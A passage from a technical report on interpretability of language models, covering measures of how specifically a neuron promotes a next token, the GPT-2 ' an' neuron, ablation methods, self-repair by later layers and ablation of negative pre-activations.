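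The opposite mistake is easy to make for a rare token. If A keeps the same recall and false-alarm rate but the token follows only one position in 10,000, precision falls to 0.3% while lift rises to 29. Precision is low because the token is rare, and A still responds to context exactly as before. Comparing lifts across tokens or samples is also risky, because lift cannot exceed $1/\pi$, which is 50 in the original text, 2 in the balanced sample and 10,000 for the rare token.

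Plain accuracy is an even worse measure. If we count activation above the threshold as a prediction that the token comes next, neuron A is right at 968 of the 1,000 positions, while a neuron that never exceeded the threshold would be right at 980.

A's recall is uncertain because it is estimated from only 20 targets. With 18 of them above the threshold, a standard 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Many tokens are far rarer than one in fifty, so finding even 20 targets can require hundreds of thousands of positions.

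### When the measures mislead

The ratio is misleading when its denominator is close to zero or negative. A neuron that contributes 0.02 logits at targets and 0.001 elsewhere has the same ratio as A, though its effect is negligible. If the average is 2.0 at targets and −0.1 elsewhere, the ratio is −20, even though the neuron is more specific than A. If the averages are −2.0 at targets and −0.1 elsewhere, the ratio is 20, but the neuron suppresses the token at targets instead of promoting it.

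The normalised difference has similar trouble with negative values. With averages of 2 and −1 it equals 3, outside its supposed range. *Feature contamination* (2024), which also studies image classifiers, uses a variant that compares the highest class average with the average over all classes. It puts absolute values in the denominator and adds a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero. Applied to target and off-target means, this gives

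$$S'=\frac{\mu_T-\mu_O}{|\mu_T|+|\mu_O|+\epsilon}.$$

The variant stays between −1 and 1, but it is practically 1 whenever $\mu_T$ is positive and $\mu_O$ is negative, so averages of 0.01 and −0.01 score as high as 2 and −2. In a gated model, where many activations are negative, a researcher would need to report the two averages alongside the index.

The difference of means never has this problem, but it does not show how much the neuron contributes away from targets. A nearly unconditional neuron that contributes 10.0 at targets and 9.5 elsewhere has the same difference as an entirely specific one that contributes 0.5 at targets and 0 elsewhere.

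AUC depends only on the order of the contributions, not their size. Neuron B could contribute exactly 2.0 at every target, about 1.92 at 960 off-target positions and 0.9 at the other 20, and its averages and counts would still match the table. Its AUC would then be a perfect 1, and a threshold just under 2.0 would give it a precision of 100%, even though B would raise the token's logit by almost the same amount at nearly every position. AUC measures how well the neuron's contribution predicts the token, but specificity also requires a large difference in contribution between target and off-target positions.

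Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations can also make it seem more specific than it is. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared selectivity measures on AlexNet, an early image classifier. Of the 60 images that most strongly activated one unit, 59 showed monarch butterflies, and the unit's normalised difference was above 0.9. But the collection held 1,241 monarch images, so those 59 were only 5% of the total. When they lowered the threshold to the best compromise between recall and false alarms, they reported that more than 99% of the images above it did not show monarchs.

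A neuron can therefore have high precision at its highest activations but low recall there and low precision at lower activations. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that a unit can also reach the maximum index, a normalised difference, by being active very rarely, even without high precision among its top images. For example, a neuron that is active at one of the 20 targets and nowhere else has $\mu_O=0$ and $S=1$, although it misses the other 19.

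Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures for faults of this kind. They took the correct description of the inputs that activate each neuron and made it too narrow by deleting half of its labels at random, or too broad by doubling the number of labels with randomly chosen inputs. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases, and they required this for more than 90% of neurons.

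They swap precision and recall relative to this report, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity. In this report's terms, recall, the difference of means and AUC failed to detect the narrow description, and precision failed to detect the broad one. The main cause was imbalance, since most inputs neither activate the neuron nor carry the label.

Recall, difference of means and AUC can all miss that a neuron promotes a second token. Suppose a neuron is equally active before " though" and " however", but the researcher counts only " though" as a target. Recall is still perfect, and the difference of means and AUC barely drop because " however" accounts for a tiny share of off-target positions. Precision falls sharply, because the activations before " however" count as false positives.

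Two measures that passed both tests are the correlation between activation and label, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

F1 is 0.53 for neuron A and 0.04 for neuron B. Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the measures on neurons with known functions, such as the output units of image classifiers, and correlation identified the right descriptions most reliably. However, correlation failed the test with broad descriptions when half of the sample came from the neuron's strongest activations and half was random. A measure that passes the tests can still depend on sampling. For example, neuron A's F1 would be 0.93 in the balanced sample.

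### Easy and hard off-target positions

In random text, almost any token is implausible at almost any position. A neuron can look highly specific to " an" merely by staying inactive in the middle of words and after full stops, where " an" can't come next. Random off-target positions are therefore an easy test, which is enough to rule out a neuron like B but can't show whether a neuron distinguishes the right token from its closest alternatives.

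A harder test takes its off-target positions only from places where the token was plausible but another one came. For " an", these are mainly the places where the text continues with " a". Suppose that neuron A's 30 false alarms all fall among 60 such positions and that it stays below the threshold at the other 920 off-target positions. Its false-alarm rate is then 3.1% over all off-target positions but 50% over the plausible ones. If the off-target half of a balanced sample comes only from plausible positions, the neuron's expected precision is 64%, compared with 97% when that half comes from random text. The 64% measures how well the neuron's activity distinguishes " an" from " a", while the 97% mostly measures how well it distinguishes positions where an article is due from other positions.

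Researchers can find hard positions by writing pairs of prompts that differ in one word, so that the token fits only one of them. They can also use tasks with known answers, such as closing parentheses, where precision and recall concern a few competing tokens. In ordinary text, they can pick positions where the model gave the token a substantial probability but a different token came next. This last method has a flaw, because the neuron under study helped produce that probability. A neuron that wrongly promotes the token will create hard positions where its own contribution is high. Choosing the positions with a different model would make the selection depend less on the neuron.

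Some false alarms are unavoidable because the same text can continue in different ways. A false alarm is a much smaller fault where the token had a 40% chance of coming next than where it had no chance, but a single precision figure counts both equally. Researchers can see the difference by grouping off-target positions by the token's probability, again preferably from another model.

A neuron's activity can also depend on where in the text a position falls. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They found neurons that are active in particular stretches of a text, such as its first few tokens, almost regardless of its content. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten of these neurons together covered every position. If a token is common near the start of documents,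 a neuron active there could appear specific to that token. Drawing target and off-target positions from the same parts of the text would prevent this error.

### Following the current token or the next one

The neuron that promotes " York" after "New" responds to the current token, which happens to be a good cue for the next one. Many neurons respond to the current token, and in random text they can have high specificity scores for the tokens they promote.

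Voita and colleagues searched OPT for neurons that respond almost exclusively to the current token. OPT uses ReLU, and they counted any activation above zero as active. For each neuron, they first checked whether one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. Of those tokens, they kept the ones that activated the neuron at least 95% of the times they occurred. The neuron qualified as a token detector if the tokens they kept still accounted for at least 95% of its activations. These criteria amount to 95% precision and 95% recall for the current token.

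Voita and colleagues looked at the first half of the network, using more than five million tokens of text, and found 5,351 detectors in the largest model. Most respond to variants of one word, such as those with and without a capital or a leading space. One detector in layer 5 responds to "weather" and its variants, and its output weights promote " patterns" and " conditions". Another responds to "school" and promotes " district". In over 80% of the detectors, the output weights also point away from the tokens that activate them. They interpret this as the model removing the current token from the residual stream while adding candidates for the next one.

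The "weather" neuron shows why specificity for the next token needs its own test. Imagine a text of a million tokens in which "weather" occurs 200 times, " patterns" occurs 100 times, and " patterns" directly follows "weather" 20 times. A perfect "weather" detector then has a precision of 10% and a recall of 20% for " patterns". The base rate of " patterns" is 0.01%, so the lift is 1,000. This makes the neuron look highly specific to " patterns", but the figures reflect which words tend to follow "weather" in English. The detector might respond in exactly the same way in the 180 cases where another word follows.

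Keeping the current token fixed separates the two possibilities. For a current token $u$, the relevant difference is

$$D_u=\mathbb E[c\mid\text{target},u]-\mathbb E[c\mid\text{off-target},u].$$

$D_u$ is close to zero if the neuron responds only to "weather", and positive if its activity also depends on how likely the wider context makes " patterns". The detectors' 95% criteria can't distinguish these cases, because they count only whether a neuron is active, and the strength of its activity could still vary with the earlier text. To call a neuron a context-conditioned promoter in a strong sense, a researcher would need to show that $D_u$ is positive for the current tokens that activate it.

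Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, provide a way to screen units for dependence on the current token without choosing a token first. If $p_d$ is the share of a unit's total activation that occurs when the current token is $d$, the token entropy is

$$H=-\sum_d p_d\log p_d.$$

When positions are grouped by their current token, a low entropy means that a few tokens account for most of a unit's activation. This measure has been applied to units of the residual stream, but the formula also works for feed-forward neurons whose activations are never negative. Grouping positions by the next token instead would show how concentrated the activation is on positions before a few particular tokens. Frequent tokens have a larger share even if a unit is equally active everywhere, so a researcher should compare both entropies with those of a unit with constant activation.

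### The " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large

Miller and Neo (2023) found the best-known neuron for a single output token in a hackathon project. They wanted to know how GPT-2 chooses between " a" and " an", since the choice depends on a word the model has not yet produced. They could hardly get the smallest GPT-2 to predict " an", so they moved to GPT-2 Large. Their prompt described someone picking a pear from a pear tree and then ended "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave " an" a probability of 64%.

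Miller and Neo first applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer, a technique called the logit lens. The difference between the logits of " an" and " a" jumped after the feed-forward part of layer 31.

They then used activation patching, which copies part of one run of the model into another. They ran the prompt again with "lemon" in place of "apple", so that the model preferred " a", and replaced one component's output with its value from the apple run. If $\Delta$ is the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a", the share of the original preference that this restores is

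$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{lemon}}}{\Delta_{\text{apple}}-\Delta_{\text{lemon}}}.$$

Patching the whole feed-forward part of layer 31 restored 49%, and patching only neuron 892 in that layer restored 50%, so the rest of the layer contributed nothing useful on this prompt. The apple and lemon prompts are a hard comparison because both call for an article next. But they are only one pair, and many other neurons might differ between two prompts about fruit.

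Miller and Neo next looked for the same behaviour in ordinary text. They checked Neuroscope, an online tool that lists the twenty texts on which each GPT-2 neuron is most active, and found that the neuron was most active just before " an". Because those examples cover only the highest activations, they also ran the model on about ten million tokens from the Pile, a large and varied text collection. They sorted positions into narrow bands by the neuron's activation and calculated how often " an" was the model's top prediction in each band. The proportion rose with the activation until " an" was always the top prediction. The trend was somewhat noisy, which they suggested was because other parts of the model also influence the prediction or because rival tokens sometimes rise at the same time.

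This graph is strong evidence that the neuron's activity varies with context and that this variation correlates with " an". A neuron with constant activation would have filled a single band. But the graph shows what the model predicted, while specificity depends on which token actually came next, and the two differ greatly here. " an" occurred about 12,000 times in the text (0.12% of positions), but the model ranked it first only about 1,500 times. Even if all of those predictions were correct, seven out of eight occurrences of " an" were not the model's top prediction.

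The neuron itself adds to the logit of " an", which accounts for some of the relation between its activation and the prediction. Counting actual occurrences of " an" in each activation band would avoid this problem. The fraction of positions in each band where " an" follows would give precision, and the share of all occurrences that fall in the higher bands would give recall. Restricting the comparison to positions where " a" or " an" follows would then show how well the neuron tells the two apart outside the orchard prompt.

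Few other neurons gave such a clean graph. The same graph for Miller and Neo's " though" neuron, number 1921 in layer 28, was much messier. They suggested that positions where " however" ranked highest contributed to the noise. They also plotted the five best of their mutually matched pairs and saw strong correlations in all of them. That makes six clean cases among the model's 184,320 feed-forward neurons, though they did not check most of the others this way. The exclusive match can't fully explain the " an" neuron's clean graph, because that neuron also favours "An", " An" and "an". Miller and Neo guessed that these variants are too rare, or too weakly promoted, to disturb the graph.

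A commenter asked why Miller and Neo had picked this task, since a clean result would be less impressive if they had tried many simple tasks and kept the best. They replied that it was the first thing they had looked at in a 48-hour hackathon. They agreed that patching shows the neuron's importance only for that particular prompt, and said this was why they had examined the larger text and the output weights.

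Another reader thought that the neuron accounted for only about 0.4 of the 1.5 logits that layer 31 seemed to add, and asked where the rest came from. Miller and Neo replied that the two graphs used different scales and that the neuron alone restored as much as the whole layer. They also asked why patching layer 31 restored only half of the preference when, judging by the logit lens, all of it seemed to come from that layer. They weren't sure, but thought that layer 33 might add a lot to the " a" logit in the lemon run, and that patching layer 31 would hardly affect this. The same reader noticed that the first thirty layers moved the model towards " a". The suggested explanation was that these layers predict an article, and " a" is the more common one.

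The neuron's input weights are also similar to the vector for " an", though less so than its output weights. According to a reply to a question about what activates the neuron, this makes it at least partly a "signal boosting" neuron, which strengthens a preference for " an" already in the residual stream. If so, it resembles the enrichment neurons of Gerstner and Schütze, and its specificity comes largely from earlier layers.

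A commenter also noted that GPT-2's token " an" has no space after it, so it could be the first piece of a longer word, such as "antagonist". Some positions where " an" is the target may therefore not call for an article, and a neuron that responds only to the article would correctly stay inactive there.

### The same choice in newer models

No later study appears to have repeated the neuron-level measurement in a newer model, but several have examined how newer models choose between "a" and "an". In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave five Qwen-3 models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should lead to "an accountant". All five usually chose "a" when it was correct. The two smallest never chose "an", and only the largest chose it more than 80% of the time when it was correct. The weakness that Miller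 and Neo saw in GPT-2 therefore persists in much newer small models.

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that learn to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from a small number of active units, called features. Features for the planned word, such as "accountant", activated other features that directly promoted the right article. These article features are not neurons of the model, but they occupy the same place in the computation as the " an" neuron. Hanna and Ameisen also think it likely that many features respond only to some article being due and promote "a" and "an" together. Such a feature would score well as a promoter of "an" when compared against random text, but near chance when compared against positions where "a" follows.

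Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, found a related mechanism in three models with between one and three billion parameters. At the position where the models predict the article, they also predict the word that will follow it, and they use that word's first sound to choose between "a" and "an". Kim and Lee showed the role of sound by moving the embeddings of made-up tokens along a single direction that separates words starting with a vowel sound from words starting with a consonant sound, including exceptions such as "hour" and "university". As the tokens moved towards the vowel end, the models switched from "a" to "an", though their preference for "an" never became as strong as the opposite preference for "a". Kim and Lee did not trace the choice to individual neurons, but their result suggests that a hard test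 for an " an" neuron should vary the first sound of the expected word and keep the rest of the sentence the same.

A different set of neurons acts after the article. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Meta's Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence predictions together. One group promotes words that begin with a vowel once " an" has appeared. On held-out text, the group passed their tests of influence on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". That percentage is a form of precision with respect to the current token. To estimate recall, they sampled 8,000 prompts ending in the article, regardless of whether the group had passed, and found that six of its neurons mattered on most of them. The GPT-2 neuron's task is harder because it must act before the article appears.

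Shilov and colleagues also describe a group of six neurons that promotes "each" only as part of the phrase "each other". After the text "farmers often come together to help", the model gives "each" a probability of 81%. Such a group's recall depends on how the researcher defines a target. If every occurrence of "each" counts, the group misses the ordinary ones, as in "each day". If only occurrences in "each other" count, the ordinary ones become off-target positions, and they are among the hardest to distinguish from targets because the next token is the same.

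## What removing a neuron shows

A researcher can ablate a neuron to find out what the model would have predicted without it. This means overwriting the neuron's activation, rerunning the model and comparing the two outputs. The difference includes the response of later layers, which the direct contribution does not.

On a single prompt where the token is correct, removing either kind of promoter makes the token less likely. Ablation can separate the two only if the researcher compares several replacement values for the activation or measures the effect at positions where the token is not correct.

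### Three replacement values

The researcher first runs the model normally and keeps its predictions. In a second run, they replace the neuron's activation $a_i(x)$ with another value $\tilde a$ and let the model continue from there. If later layers didn't respond and the final scaling stayed the same, the logit of token $t$ would change by

$$\Delta z_t=\frac{(\tilde a-a_i(x))\,s_{i,t}}{r(x)}.$$

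The common ablations differ only in $\tilde a$, the value that replaces the neuron's activation. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which removes the neuron's whole output. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average activation over a reference text, which leaves a constant output in place and removes only the variation around it. Resampling ablation sets it to the neuron's activation on another text, either drawn at random or chosen because it lacks a particular cue.

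Every change in this section is the ablated run minus the original run, so a neuron raises a quantity if removing the neuron gives a negative change. Removing a promoter gives a negative change in the token's logit and, at target positions, a positive change in the loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) subtract in the opposite order in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, so a positive number in their results means that a component supports the answer.

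Each replacement value has a drawback. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zero ablation can push a model away from its normal activations, especially if the neuron is never close to zero. A mean can be just as unnatural. If a gated neuron's activation is near −1 at half of all positions and near 1 at the rest, its mean is 0, a value it hardly ever takes. Resampled values are always activations the neuron actually had, but they vary from draw to draw, so the researcher has to average over many runs.

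### Direct and total effects

Suppose there is only one layer $F$ after the neuron. Let $n=a_iw_i$ be the neuron's output and $h$ everything else in the residual stream at that point. The final stream is then

$$h+n+F(h+n).$$

The neuron's output appears twice, once on its own and once inside the later layer. Deleting only the separate $n$ gives $h+F(h+n)$, and the resulting change in the logit is the direct effect. Deleting $n$ only from the input of $F$ gives $h+n+F(h)$, and the change is the indirect effect. Deleting both, as an ordinary ablation does, gives $h+F(h)$, and the change is the total effect. Path patching can measure the direct and indirect effects separately because it replaces a component's output along some routes and not others.

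A neuron in the last layer has no later layer to act through, so its direct and total effects differ only because of the final normalisation. For neurons in earlier layers, the difference can be large. Attention in later layers also carries a neuron's effects forward through the text, so if a researcher ablates the neuron at every position, the change at a target position includes the effects of removing it at earlier positions. Ablating it only at the target position avoids this but requires a separate run for each position.

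### What each ablation removes

The invented neurons A and B from the previous section show why it helps to use both zero and mean ablation. Both contribute 2.0 logits at the 20 target positions, but at the other 980, A contributes 0.1 and B contributes 1.9. Zero ablation at the targets therefore removes 2.0 logits in either case and doesn't distinguish them.

Averaged over all 1,000 positions, A contributes 0.138 and B contributes 1.902. If the final scaling is about the same everywhere, mean ablation leaves these amounts in place. At the targets it therefore removes about 1.86 logits from A and only 0.10 from B. With $\pi$ as the share of target positions in the reference text, the amount removed at targets is

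$$\mu_T-\bigl(\pi\mu_T+(1-\pi)\mu_O\bigr)=(1-\pi)(\mu_T-\mu_O).$$

For a rare token, this is almost exactly the difference of means $D$. So mean ablation at target positions tests specificity, while zero ablation there measures only how much the neuron contributes.

The formula also shows that a badly chosen reference text can ruin the test. If every position in the text is a target, $\pi$ is 1 and mean ablation removes nothing from either neuron on average. Someone could easily make this mistake by taking the mean over the same prompts on which the token is correct. If half the positions are targets, mean ablation removes 0.95 logits from A, half as much as it should.

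### What happens to the loss

Let $p$ be the probability of the token before ablation, and suppose that ablation removes $c$ from its logit and leaves all other logits alone. The new probability is

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{-c}}{1-p+p\,e^{-c}}.$$

At a target position, the loss changes by

$$\ln\frac{p}{p'}=c+\ln(1-p+p\,e^{-c}),$$

which is positive whenever $c$ is positive. At an off-target position, the actual next token is some other token. Its own logit hasn't changed, but the denominator of the softmax is smaller, so its probability rises and the loss changes by

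$$\ln(1-p+p\,e^{-c}),$$

which is negative whenever $c$ is positive. Removing an unconditional promoter should therefore raise the loss at targets and lower it everywhere else.

Suppose the token has probability 0.5 at each target and 0.02 at each off-target position. Lowering its logit by 2.0 at a target raises the loss by 1.43 nats, or 28.7 nats over 20 targets. Lowering its logit by 1.9 at an off-target position reduces the loss by only 0.017 nats, but there are 980 such positions. The table gives the total change for each group.

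| | Zero ablation, 20 targets | Zero ablation, 980 off-target | Mean ablation, 20 targets | Mean ablation, 980 off-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | +28.7 | −1.9 | +26.3 | +0.8 |
| Neuron B | +28.7 | −16.8 | +1.0 | +0.04 |

Zero ablation of B raises the total loss by 11.9 nats, so B lowers the model's average loss even though it promotes the token almost everywhere. A rise in average loss after zero ablation shows that a neuron is useful but is weak evidence about its specificity. Mean ablation is more informative here. Replacing B's activation with a constant raises the loss by only about 1 nat, because the constant provides most of B's benefit.

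Removing B would lower the average loss on a text where the token's off-target probability was above about 3.4%. The model's average probability for the token would then be about twice the token's actual frequency. Training should prevent this on text like the training data, but it could happen on other kinds of text, such as code without comments if the neuron promotes a common English word.

Resampling from random positions gives nearly the same result as mean ablation at the targets. It does more harm off-target, about 2.1 nats for neuron A compared with 0.8 for mean ablation, because two draws in a hundred put a strong activation where it doesn't belong. Mean ablation instead puts the same small constant at every position, which is less harmful.

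The same reasoning gives the expected change in loss for other kinds of neuron:

| Neuron | Zero ablation, targets | Zero ablation, off-target | Mean ablation, targets | Mean ablation, off-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes the token mainly at targets | + | slightly − | + | slightly + |
| Promotes it everywhere | + | − | near 0 | near 0 |
| Suppresses it mainly at targets | − | slightly + | − | slightly − |
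| Suppresses it everywhere | − | + | near 0 | near 0 |
| Suppresses it mainly off-target | slightly − | + | + | slightly + |
| Adds the same to every token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The year-suppressing neuron of Gurnee and colleagues, which is most active just before a year, belongs in the third row. A neuron that suppresses the token mainly off-target has the same signs under mean ablation as a context-conditioned promoter, because both make the token relatively more likely where it belongs. Zero ablation at the targets distinguishes them, since removing the promoter there does a lot of damage and removing the suppressor does almost none.

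These signs hold for direct effects on one token's logit. They can differ if the neuron also changes the logits of other likely tokens or if removing it changes the output of later layers.

### Logits, centred logits and probabilities

Loss is a poor measure of off-target promotion. If an incorrect token has a probability of 0.02, removing the token entirely would lower the loss by only 0.0202 nats, so removing even a very large contribution to it would barely change the loss.

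Measuring the change in the token's probability can mislead in a related way. Zero ablation of neuron B lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.12 at a target position and from 0.020 to 0.003 at an off-target position. The drop is more than twenty times as large at the target, so B looks highly specific, although it adds nearly the same amount to the token's logit in both places. The softmax function turns the same change in logits into a much smaller change in probability when the probability is close to 0 or 1.

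Raw logits avoid this problem, but they include shifts that all tokens share. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) compared methods for tracing a prediction back to the input words. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, and one established method, applied to the predicted token's raw logit, passed their test on only 6% of examples because it mostly explained this arbitrary offset. They instead used the centred logit, which is the raw logit minus the average over the vocabulary.

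Chen and colleagues write that centring makes a component's score measure how much it raises the token's probability. Centring removes shifts shared by all tokens, but the average it subtracts weights every token equally, while the softmax gives far more weight to likely tokens. The centred logit and the probability can therefore also change in different ways. In the following invented cases, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The token under study has a probability of 0.30, one rival has 0.69, and all the others share the remaining 0.01.

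| What the neuron adds | Raw logit | Centred logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to every token | +2 | 0 | stays at 0.30 |
| −1 to the token, −3 to all others | −1 | +2 | rises to 0.76 |
| 1 to the token, 3 to the rival | +1 | +1 | falls to 0.06 |
| 1 to the token, 2 to all the unlikely tokens | +1 | −1 | rises to 0.52 |

In the third case, the neuron raises a strong competing token, which hardly affects the average over 50,000 tokens. In the last case, it mostly raises tokens that already had almost no probability. Partition neurons, which shift most of the vocabulary, could produce this pattern in a real model.

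The token's log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are a better measure of specificity. They always move in the same direction as the probability. If removing the neuron changes only the token's own logit, by $-c$, the log-odds also change by exactly $-c$, whatever $p$ is. Removing neuron B changes the log-odds by −2.0 at targets and −1.9 elsewhere, while removing neuron A changes them by −2.0 and −0.1. The logit difference works equally well when the token has one obvious alternative, as with "a" and "an", but it misses any effect on other competing tokens. Loss is still the right measure of whether the neuron helps the model overall.

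### When later layers compensate

When a researcher removes a component, later layers often make up for part of the loss. This is called self-repair, and it can make an important component look unimportant. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small and sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which should end with "Alice". Attention heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that the correct name normally leads the other name by 2.57 logits, and that removing three name movers reduces this lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate.

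According to Ahmad and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues in 2023 described compensation between whole layers in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model, and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda published the most systematic study in 2024. They attributed self-repair partly to the final normalisation and partly to a few late feed-forward neurons that oppose an earlier attention head and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that the process is noisy and probably has no single explanation.

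Some simple algebra shows how self-repair distorts an ablation. Suppose a neuron contributes $c$ to a token's logit and later layers respond to this by adding $g\,c$. Removing the neuron then changes the logit by

$$\Delta z_t=-(1+g)\,c.$$

With $c=2$ and $g=-0.5$, the logit falls by only 1. With $g=-1.2$, it rises by 0.4, so the ablation makes a promoter look like a suppressor. If $g$ is the same at every position, the total effects at target and off-target positions shrink by the same factor, and their ratio doesn't change.

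The response may well vary with context, though. McDougall and colleagues, as cited by Ahmad and colleagues, found a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses whatever token the model is predicting. Such a head would respond most where the token is already likely, which is mainly at target positions. Suppose $g$ is −0.8 at targets and 0 elsewhere. Neuron A's total effect would be 0.4 logits at targets and 0.1 elsewhere, a ratio of 4, compared with 20 for its direct contributions. Neuron B's would be 0.4 and 1.9, so it would appear to promote the token mainly outside target positions.

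#### Does removal switch something on?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair occurs because the compensating components were already working against the removed one and ablation releases this opposition, not because dormant components switch on after damage. They tested this idea on four models of seven to nine billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. Each statement had a partner of the opposite truth value that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, giving just one or two neurons their activations from the partner statement removed 53–57% of the model's preference for the right answer.

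Ahmad and colleagues varied the activations of these core neurons gradually instead of deleting the neurons. Let $a$ be a neuron's activation on one statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner statement. An ablation that sets the activation to $v$ has the "dose"

$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a},\qquad m=\frac{a+a'}{2}.$$

The dose is 1 if the activation stays as it was, 0 if it is halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 if it takes the partner's value. At each dose, the researchers measured how 81 later neurons and similar units affected the verdict. Between doses of 1 and −1, the units' contributions changed roughly along straight lines, and lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at the doses in between well. A unit that switches on after damage should instead contribute nothing until some threshold. Of the 81 units, 52 were "counterweights", which opposed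 the core neurons' signal, and 16 passed it on. One counterweight neuron in Gemma-2-9B worked against the correct verdict in the intact model and supported it once the core signal was sufficiently reversed.

By the dose formula, zero ablation is also a much more extreme intervention on a neuron that promotes a token everywhere than on one that promotes it in context. Here the pair is a target position and an off-target position, and the formula uses contributions instead of activations. Neuron A contributes 2.0 and 0.1, so zero ablation has a dose of about −1.1, which is nearly the same as giving the neuron its ordinary off-target value. Neuron B contributes 2.0 and 1.9, so the dose is −39. Ahmad and colleagues found that the straight line breaks down beyond −1, so the way later layers respond to losing B could be a poor guide to how they treat it in a normal run. This is another reason to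 give more weight to mean ablation for a neuron that is always active.

Their study covers one task and one answer position, and they chose units whose output weights involve words for truth or falsehood. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. That figure may not hold for zero ablation, which can shrink the residual stream. Their main intervention need not do so, because it swaps one natural activation for another.

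*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) supports part of this account and complicates the rest. Its experiments removed ten of Pythia-410M's attention heads that retrieve earlier text, one at a time. Other heads had been suppressing the copied token, and their suppression fell almost to zero by the tenth removal, as the released-counterweight idea predicts. Backup heads also contributed more as the ten were removed. But cutting only the ten heads' direct connection to the backup heads, without removing the ten, made the backup response disappear or become slightly negative. The backup heads must therefore have responded to more than the loss of direct input, perhaps to changes that reached them through components in between.

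#### Correction in the intact model

Later layers also counteract earlier ones in an intact model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's output, with an average cosine of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not have this pattern.

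The researchers then scaled one layer's output up or down before the next layer received it. The correction grew almost linearly with the size of the output. When they removed the output, the next layer often produced a similar one, particularly in the early layers. They suggest that each layer adds several candidates and the next layer removes those that don't fit, but they did not test this.

If it is right, a neuron could count as an unconditional promoter when judged by its direct contribution and as a context-conditioned one when judged by its total effect. It would raise the token's logit at nearly every position, and the next layer would cancel the increase wherever the token didn't fit. A researcher should then report both measurements, since they would measure different things. The correction is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, so late neurons with readable token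 lists should be less affected.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* finds backups by measuring each component's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of components. A component whose effect grows a lot in the damaged model is probably a backup. The same procedure could reveal a context-conditioned promoter whose removal seems harmless because a second neuron with the same function takes over. The promoter would have a large direct contribution at target positions but a small total effect, and removing both neurons would do far more damage than the two separate removals combined.

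### Removing the cue instead of the neuron

Another way to avoid self-repair is to leave the neuron in place and remove its cue from the text. A neuron that promotes the token only in context should then contribute less, while one that promotes it everywhere should contribute about as much as before.

Chen and colleagues did this with attention heads in GPT-2 small. They traced the prediction of "Alice" back through the model and gave each head a share of the credit, then did the same for matched prompts in which no name occurs twice. A layer-3 head that earlier research had identified as a detector of repeated names accounted for 4.4% of the credit going into a later group of heads when a name was repeated, and 0.2% when none was. Head 11 in layer 0 accounted for 13.9% with the repetition and 14.4% without it. Chen and colleagues propose that layer-0 components act like a bias term, contributing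 to every prompt whether or not it involves the task.

A component with stable credit may still have a role in the task. Two of the layer-0 heads, for example, are known to detect repeated names, and one of them received more credit without repetition. The test also needs a matched text without the cue, which is easy to write for a neuron tied to a clear pattern, but Chen and colleagues had no such text for a task about comparing years.

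### Removing only negative activations

An ablation can also be limited to one part of a neuron's range. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (ICLR 2026), Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) asked whether models actually use negative pre-activations. A pre-activation is the number that goes into a neuron's non-linear function. In a gated neuron, it measures how closely the residual stream matches the gate vector.

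For each model they selected neurons whose pre-activations are distributed very differently from a normal distribution, because such neurons tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs. They call these "Wasserstein neurons", after the measure of distance between distributions that they used. They then replaced every negative pre-activation $q$ of the selected neurons with zero and left positive values alone:

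$$q'=\max(q,0).$$

Because Swish is zero at zero, setting a gated neuron's negative gate inputs to zero has the same effect as zero-ablating the neuron only at positions where its gate is negative.

Kong and colleagues applied this to the top 1% of neurons in each layer of three models and compared the results with two controls. One control silenced the negative side of an equal number of random neurons in each layer, averaged over ten draws. The other used the neurons whose distributions were closest to normal, adding more of them until the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had risen as much as it had with the top 1%. This took 20% to 50% of each layer's neurons, depending on the model.

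The table gives accuracy on a test where the model has to assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Intact | 1% Wasserstein neurons | 1% random neurons | Same rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 55.2 | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 84.6 | 54.6 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
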